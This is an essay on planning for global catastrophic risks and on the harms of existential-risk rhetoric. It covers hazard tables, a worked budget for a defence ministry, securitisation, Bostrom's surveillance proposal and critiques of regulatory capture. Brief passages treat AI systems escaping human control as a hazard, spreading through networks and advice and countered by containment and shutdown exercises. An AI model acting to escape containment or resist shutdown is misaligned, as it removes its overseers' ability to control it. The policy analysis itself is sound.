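Layers show when to act, but not what to protect. The scheme that Shahar Avin and his co-authors published in 2018 is more useful for that. It sorts dangers by the critical system they affect, how they spread and how prevention fails. Rickli and Vllasi summarise it as a division between natural and man-made risks, which leaves out the part that planners can use. The critical systems range from the climate and the human body to the networks that supply food and power. Harm can spread through air and water, through networks that people have built, or by copying itself, as viruses and computer worms do.

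| Danger | Critical system | How it spreads | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Food supply, after the cities hit | Soot in the stratosphere, the end of trade | A false alarm or a crisis that leaders mishandle |
| Engineered pandemic | The human body, then every service that needs workers | From person to person | Poor oversight of laboratories, late detection |
| Attack on shared software | Payments, hospitals, power | Updates and networks | Too few suppliers, no clean backups |
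| AI systems out of control | Unknown in advance, probably several | Computer networks, and people who follow the systems' advice | Weak containment, dependence on the systems |

The second column shows why a list of hazards is a poor guide to what to buy. Nuclear war, a large asteroid and a supereruption could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, and a long blackout could leave food rotting in warehouses. A food reserve helps with all four. The column for failures is useful to different people, because it lists those who would have to change something, such as software suppliers or the officials who license laboratories.

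AI fits the scheme badly. Each of the other dangers has a characteristic way of doing damage, but a capable AI system could choose among these or combine them, so planners can't specify in advance how it would do damage. They can instead start with each critical system and ask whether it would keep working if its computers became hostile or had to be switched off.

### A defence ministry with five billion dollars

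Suppose a defence ministry has five billion dollars to spend over ten years, on top of the cost of its existing forces. The country has 50 million people, land borders and a nuclear-armed ally, and it must import fuel and medicine. Officials have nine proposals, which would cost eight billion dollars in total. All the costs except the price of the grain are invented to show the method.

| Measure | Cost ($ billion) | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack | AI out of control | Nuclear war elsewhere |
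|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain for six months | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first |
| Reserves of fuel and medicine | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manual operation of power and water, with spare transformers | 1.2 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Continuity of government, with backup radio | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic detection | 0.8 | Yes | No | Only if AI helps make a pathogen | No |
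| Separate networks for warning and command | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | Helps prevent it |
| Inspecting AI developers, practising shutdowns | 0.2 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| DNA screening, and an agreement against mirror organisms | 0.1 | Yes | No | Only if AI helps make a pathogen | No |
| More air-defence missiles | 2.0 | No | No | No | Only if the country is attacked |

The entries for pandemics and cyberattacks largely follow Jehn and colleagues, who sort measures by the catastrophes they help with. They list emergency planning and stocks of food, fuel and medicine as useful in every kind of catastrophe they studied, manual controls as useful mainly for cyberattacks, and border control as useful for pandemics. Their evidence is thin, since they counted a measure if a single source linked it to resilience. They did not study AI, so the entries in the AI column are inferences.

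The officials could proceed like this:

1. Ask the intelligence services whether any state is preparing to attack. If a neighbour is, the air-defence missiles come first, and the two billion dollars will have to come from somewhere else. Suppose the answer is no.
2. Buy the measures that help in most of the scenarios, which are the reserves, manual operation and continuity of government. With a six-month grain reserve, these cost 4.6 billion dollars.
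3. Look for dangers that these do not touch. Stored grain does nothing to stop somebody from making mirror bacteria or a hacker from alarming a nuclear-armed state. The separate command networks, the AI inspections and the rules on DNA and mirror organisms fill these gaps for 600 million dollars, and pandemic detection costs another 800 million.
4. The total is now six billion, one billion too much, so cut whatever loses least.

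The best candidate for a cut is the second half of the grain reserve. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, the ration in the best-known study of famine after a nuclear war, 50 million people need about 28,000 tonnes of grain a day, or about five million tonnes for six months. That grain costs about 1.3 billion dollars at 250 dollars a tonne, and storage accounts for the rest of the reserve's cost. Three months of grain would cover most blackouts and the early confusion of a pandemic. After a very large nuclear war, the worst harvests come in the third and fourth years. Even a six-month reserve would run out long before then, so it would only give people time to slaughter livestock and plant hardier crops. A planner who worried mainly about nuclear famine might well keep all the grain and cut something else.

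Planners should then test the plan against combinations of hazards, which can reveal problems that a table with one column per hazard misses. Manual operation works badly in a pandemic because it needs crews at substations and pumping stations when many of them are ill. The ministry could train army engineers to do the work, which an electricity company could not easily arrange for itself. Grain is not much use until somebody mills it, so in a blackout some of the stored fuel has to go to the mills.

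The table is a limited guide because the officials counted how many scenarios each measure helps in, which crudely assumes that every scenario is equally likely and equally bad. If they thought a severe pandemic was ten times as likely as any of the other scenarios, detection would move to the top.

The proposals deliberately leave out border closure. Jehn and colleagues report that during COVID-19, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 194 in other places. Longer closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. Closing the land borders would probably save fewer lives here than on an island, and in the other scenarios it would keep out food and fuel. Modernising the grid also involves a trade-off, since digital controls help companies share power and spot faults, but older equipment is easier to run by hand after an attack. One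 answer is to modernise but keep some controls hardwired, so that nobody can change them remotely.

### What ordinary emergency planning would have recommended anyway

Most of these measures could be justified without the concept of existential risk. Storms and strikes justify reserves of food, fuel and medicine. Electricity companies need spare transformers because equipment fails, governments have had continuity plans since the Cold War, and natural pandemics justify disease detection. These measures account for $4.4 billion of the $5 billion. Ordinary military planning would have covered the separate command networks, which cost another $300 million. Only the AI inspections, the shutdown exercises and the rules on DNA and mirror organisms would be hard to justify from past disasters, and even DNA screening can be justified as a defence against terrorism. The exact shares depend on invented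 costs, but stockpiles would cost more than rules and inspectors in any country.

Willis and colleagues reach much the same view. They note that evacuation and civil defence would be useful after a small asteroid impact, a large eruption or a limited nuclear attack, and that existing American planning frameworks suit the better-understood hazards. Preparing for catastrophes short of extinction may also help prevent extinction itself. In *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation which handles them well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when something worse arrives. That is plausible for pandemics and nuclear war, but less so for mirror bacteria, against which a country with excellent hospitals and large food reserves could still be helpless.

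The concepts mainly change the scale and design of ordinary measures. Hurricane planners normally assume that neighbouring regions are unharmed and can send crews, fuel and food within days. In a global catastrophe those regions are affected too, so reserves have to last for months and local staff have to be able to do repairs themselves. Officials also have to consider several failures at once, whereas a conventional exercise would cover a storm one year and a cyberattack the next. Jehn and colleagues think that most countries invest little or nothing in preparing for catastrophes on this scale, so even ordinary measures may be unfunded.

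A defence ministry may also be the wrong body to pay for these preparations. In most countries, disease surveillance belongs to the health ministry, grain to the agriculture ministry and the power grid to private companies. If each plans only for its own emergencies, a reserve that would help in four different disasters may be nobody's first priority. Officials who start from the harm can at least see that all four disasters call for the same reserve, and share its cost.

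Some of the most important preparations require cooperation between countries. Even Australia, which Jehn and colleagues found was named as resilient more often than anywhere else, depends on imported fuel and medicine. They warn that bans on food exports could do particular harm, because one country's ban affects many trading partners. Governments could agree in advance to keep trading after a catastrophe. Such an agreement would be easy to sign, but nobody knows how many governments would keep to it once their own people were hungry.

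## Can calling a technology an existential threat do harm?

It can, most clearly by giving governments a reason to take powers they would not otherwise have and may not give back. Critics also say the language distracts people from present harms, reflects the values of a small group, helps the companies that use it, speeds up an arms race and scares off useful investment. The evidence for these charges is very uneven, and some apply to "existential risk" but hardly at all to "global catastrophic risk".

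### Emergency powers

In 1998 the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. It treats "security" as something people do with words. Somebody with authority declares that a valued thing, such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its existence. Leaders can then break rules that normally bind them, for example by keeping secrets or detaining people without trial, but only if the audience accepts the claim. They can use a real threat in this way as easily as an imaginary one. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue and bargain.

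Calling a technology an existential threat can make almost any measure against it look proportionate, because everyone is at risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' use of a crisis to strengthen their own authority. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk, so they were criticising their own field. They point to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and above all to nuclear weapons. Fear of a sudden Soviet attack justified letting one person, the American president, order a launch. It also justified unprecedented secrecy, which they doubt did much to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

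The best test case is Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The atomic bomb was grey because it needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. His argument runs roughly like this:

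1. If technology keeps developing, somebody may discover an easy way to kill people on a huge scale.
2. A few people would use it whatever the punishment. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would.
3. Secrecy would fail because others would make the same discovery, and nobody could confiscate materials as common as glass.
4. Only states that watched everyone closely enough to stop each attempt could prevent a disaster, and every state would have to do so.

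By disaster he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world's output for over a decade. In one possible surveillance system he describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers who see something suspicious can send a drone or the police. At 140 dollars per person, the system would cost about a trillion dollars a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's output.

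Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a very accurate screening system. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 worldwide. A system that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. To get down to a hundred, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

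Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but his list of policy implications includes worldwide real-time surveillance for dealing with "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Cremer and Kemp think aspiring autocrats could use arguments like his for surveillance whatever he intended, and note that a TED talk on the idea had more than 2.5 million views.

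Present evidence supports only Bostrom's milder proposals, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Nobody has found a black ball, and most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could not complete the basic steps of virus work even with AI. The milder measures would affect thousands of people, while the surveillance tags would affect billions.

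Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes looking for black-ball technologies before anyone invents them, by mapping which technologies lead to which others. Ćirković also worries that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy the world, so heavy surveillance could add to the danger. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known real group that wanted to destroy the world, grew up in democratic Japan.

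Alarm about AI has so far led to smaller exceptions to normal politics. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a national-security directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and was given no specific reasons, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan website. Senators of both parties have meanwhile negotiated a bill that would also let the government block unsafe models, but companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

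### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp's other main objection is to the values behind the most influential work on existential risk, which they say combines three beliefs: that technology could give our descendants better, posthuman lives; that the best future contains the most total well-being; and that we should often choose whatever is best for the very long run. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the second belief. Under Bostrom's original definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone and a fair, sustainable world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would both be existential catastrophes. Most people would probably not put the two in the same category.

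They also worry about who pays for the research. By their count, as of December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose founders include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given 196 million dollars for work on risks from AI, 99 million for biosecurity and 37 million for other work on global catastrophes. They want researchers to separate the question of what could kill everyone from that of which futures are best, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the field's policy proposals.

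In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer said that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because it might offend funders. She did not know whether their fear was justified. Several grantmakers replied that criticism would not count against anyone, and one offered to fund more of it. These promises were useful, but researchers can censor themselves even when no funder would punish them.

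Other readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and made claims without arguing for them. They complained that it did not explain how assemblies would represent people not yet born. One objected to its suggestion that a future without industry might be acceptable, because nearly half of all children died in societies without industry. Assemblies might also neglect unfamiliar dangers, a serious drawback when the aim is to prevent something that has never happened.

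The objection about values is strongest against the wider sense of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to agree that extinction is bad, so the objection mostly does not apply to the definition in US law or to definitions of global catastrophe that count deaths. They also suspect that searching for a single cause of extinction favours AI over climate change, because it is easier to tell a complete story about a system nobody has built. They may be partly right, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament the superforecasters, few of whom had links to effective altruism, also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

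### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias, the third saw headlines about benefits, and the fourth saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause each of several outcomes,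 how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings, compared with seeing no headlines. The first two rows use a scale of 1 to 5 and the others a scale of 1 to 10. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
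|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |

Participants became more worried about existential threats but still considered immediate harms likelier. The paper's title slightly overstates its results, because the drop of 0.42 pointed towards distraction and narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

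The experiments cannot show the effects on budgets and laws. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget. The participants were also online volunteers who answered soon after reading five headlines, while ministers hear from lobbyists and advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly concludes that the effects on funding, agendas and regulators are still an open question.

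In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point to cases where governments addressed current harms despite warnings about existential risk. In 2024, Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They concede that there could be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do little against existential risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk. Their examples show that governments can deal with both subjects, but nobody knows which other laws would have passed if there had been less talk of extinction. Newsom also signed a law on catastrophic risk a year later, though its threshold of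 just over 50 people dead or injured is far below extinction.

Two critics in Breakthrough Journal make a more convincing version of the objection. They think talk of extinction distracts from lesser catastrophes, and they write that an AI-assisted nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. The two concerns compete more directly here, because the same small group of specialists and funders works on both.

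### Companies that gain from alarm

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for the leading AI companies to slow down together. On 30 November he published a second essay with principles for legislation. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a new model, outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and the government to be able to block training that is too dangerous. He also wants a limit on how fast AI may help build its successors.

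Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that the likely auditors share funders and personal ties with Anthropic. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot. It cites as a precedent the American board that regulated airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a strategy of "fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

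Sacks also proposed a test in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they did not, people would know they were seeking regulatory capture (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). Amodei has since said that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That partly passes the test, but six weeks is short. A company that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals, so sincere and cynical companies would both want a rule that binds everyone.

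Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain by exaggerating the dangers of their products, since the tobacco and energy industries played theirs down. But Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and smaller rivals complained that the law would protect the company's market share. An industry leader can therefore benefit from strict rules on its own product.

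The text of a law is better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. California's strictest duties depend partly on a company's revenue, so they exempt most start-ups. They do apply to large rivals of Anthropic such as Meta, which competes by giving its models away. A bill that required expensive audits of every company would look much more like capture. Sacks has interests too, since his investment firm backs AI start-ups, though he says he and the firm have sold most of their stakes in the industry (tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*).

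The complaint about auditors deserves an answer, whoever makes it. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, but Sacks says it is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also supplied much of the public evidence on the Hugging Face attack. Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't rely on the same donors, but they answer to ministers who may want a national AI industry to succeed. Using both kinds of evaluator would at least let each check the other.

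### An arms race

Alarm can also persuade governments that they must build a dangerous technology before anyone else does. The atomic bomb is the best historical example. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible, and the United States responded by building one. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

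*Existential security* (Sears, 2020) argues that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposes humankind as the thing to protect. A country that sees a rival's AI as a threat to its survival has a reason to hurry, while one that sees uncontrolled AI as a threat to everybody has a reason to negotiate. Governments hear both messages at once. When Amodei first proposed a slowdown, Sacks answered that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused, and Trump has also argued that the United States must keep its lead (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*).

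It is hard to say how much the language itself adds to competition, because companies and governments already had commercial and military reasons to compete. Alarm can also bring rivals together, as it did in the Pugwash conferences and in the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons.

### Cyber war and the price of insurance

Johansmeyer, who has found that past cyber catastrophes cost little compared with natural disasters, argues that exaggerating cyber war also does harm because it keeps capital out of cyber insurance. A single attack could hit thousands of policyholders at once, so insurers need outside investors to share the largest losses. If investors put up 100 million dollars against a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, they expect to lose a million dollars a year and will charge somewhat more than that. If they come to believe the chance is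 5 per cent, they will want at least five million, even though hackers have become no more capable. Insurers then sell less cover or charge more for it, and firms that suffer an attack have less money to recover with.

Companies have too little cyber insurance, as the "Bashe" ransomware scenario showed, but exaggeration of the threat is only one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that the record of past attacks is short, AI is changing what attackers can do, and courts have had to decide whether policies cover attacks by states. The drug company Merck spent years in court over a claim of about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, which its insurers said was an act of war.

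Fear also leads people to buy insurance, so less alarm might reduce demand as well as price. Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker, has an interest in a larger market, just as Amodei has an interest in rules that suit Anthropic. Johansmeyer's argument is plausible, but testing it would require comparing what investors charge before and after a change in the level of alarm, while allowing for real changes in the threat.

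### The cost of saying nothing

Playing down a danger can also do harm. In September 1918, officials in Philadelphia played down the influenza outbreak and let a wartime parade go ahead before about 200,000 people. Newspapers declined to print doctors' warnings. More than 12,000 people died in the city within about six weeks. A danger can also become so familiar that nobody treats it as urgent. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes nuclear war in roughly this way.

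Speaking plainly about the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria seems to have worked well, because researchers who had hoped to make them joined the warning and no government used emergency powers.

British officials have used similar language about AI. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, said he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the harm that AI systems outside human control might do (The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025)). A stronger warning came on 5 December 2026, when Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, told the Doha Forum in Qatar that her agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks". Her examples included rogue actors using AI to develop biological weapons and to attack infrastructure and the encryption that protects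 the world economy (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*).

Others went further that week. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if governments did nothing, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026). Tallinn is a leading investor in Anthropic, but he called for a halt to training new models, which would presumably hurt his investment. He put the risk far higher than most experts and forecasters do, and he did not explain how he reached his forecast.

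Metreweli's speech fits the theory of securitisation less well than her job might suggest. Intelligence agencies do gain money and influence when people are afraid, and the public cannot check what MI6 says it is tracking, but her proposals need no exceptional powers. She called a danger catastrophic and then recommended independent tests before companies release models, crisis hotlines with China, and ordinary computer security precautions for the public. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants a global agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, said people should be "concerned" but not "alarmed" (LBC's *MI6 chief calls on Britain to 'buckle up'*).

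Governments are more likely to seek emergency powers after an attack than after a speech warning of one. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of 11 September, and Bostrom expected the public to support his surveillance system only after several cities had been destroyed. Legislators who want court oversight and time limits in an AI or biological emergency would therefore do better to write them into law beforehand.
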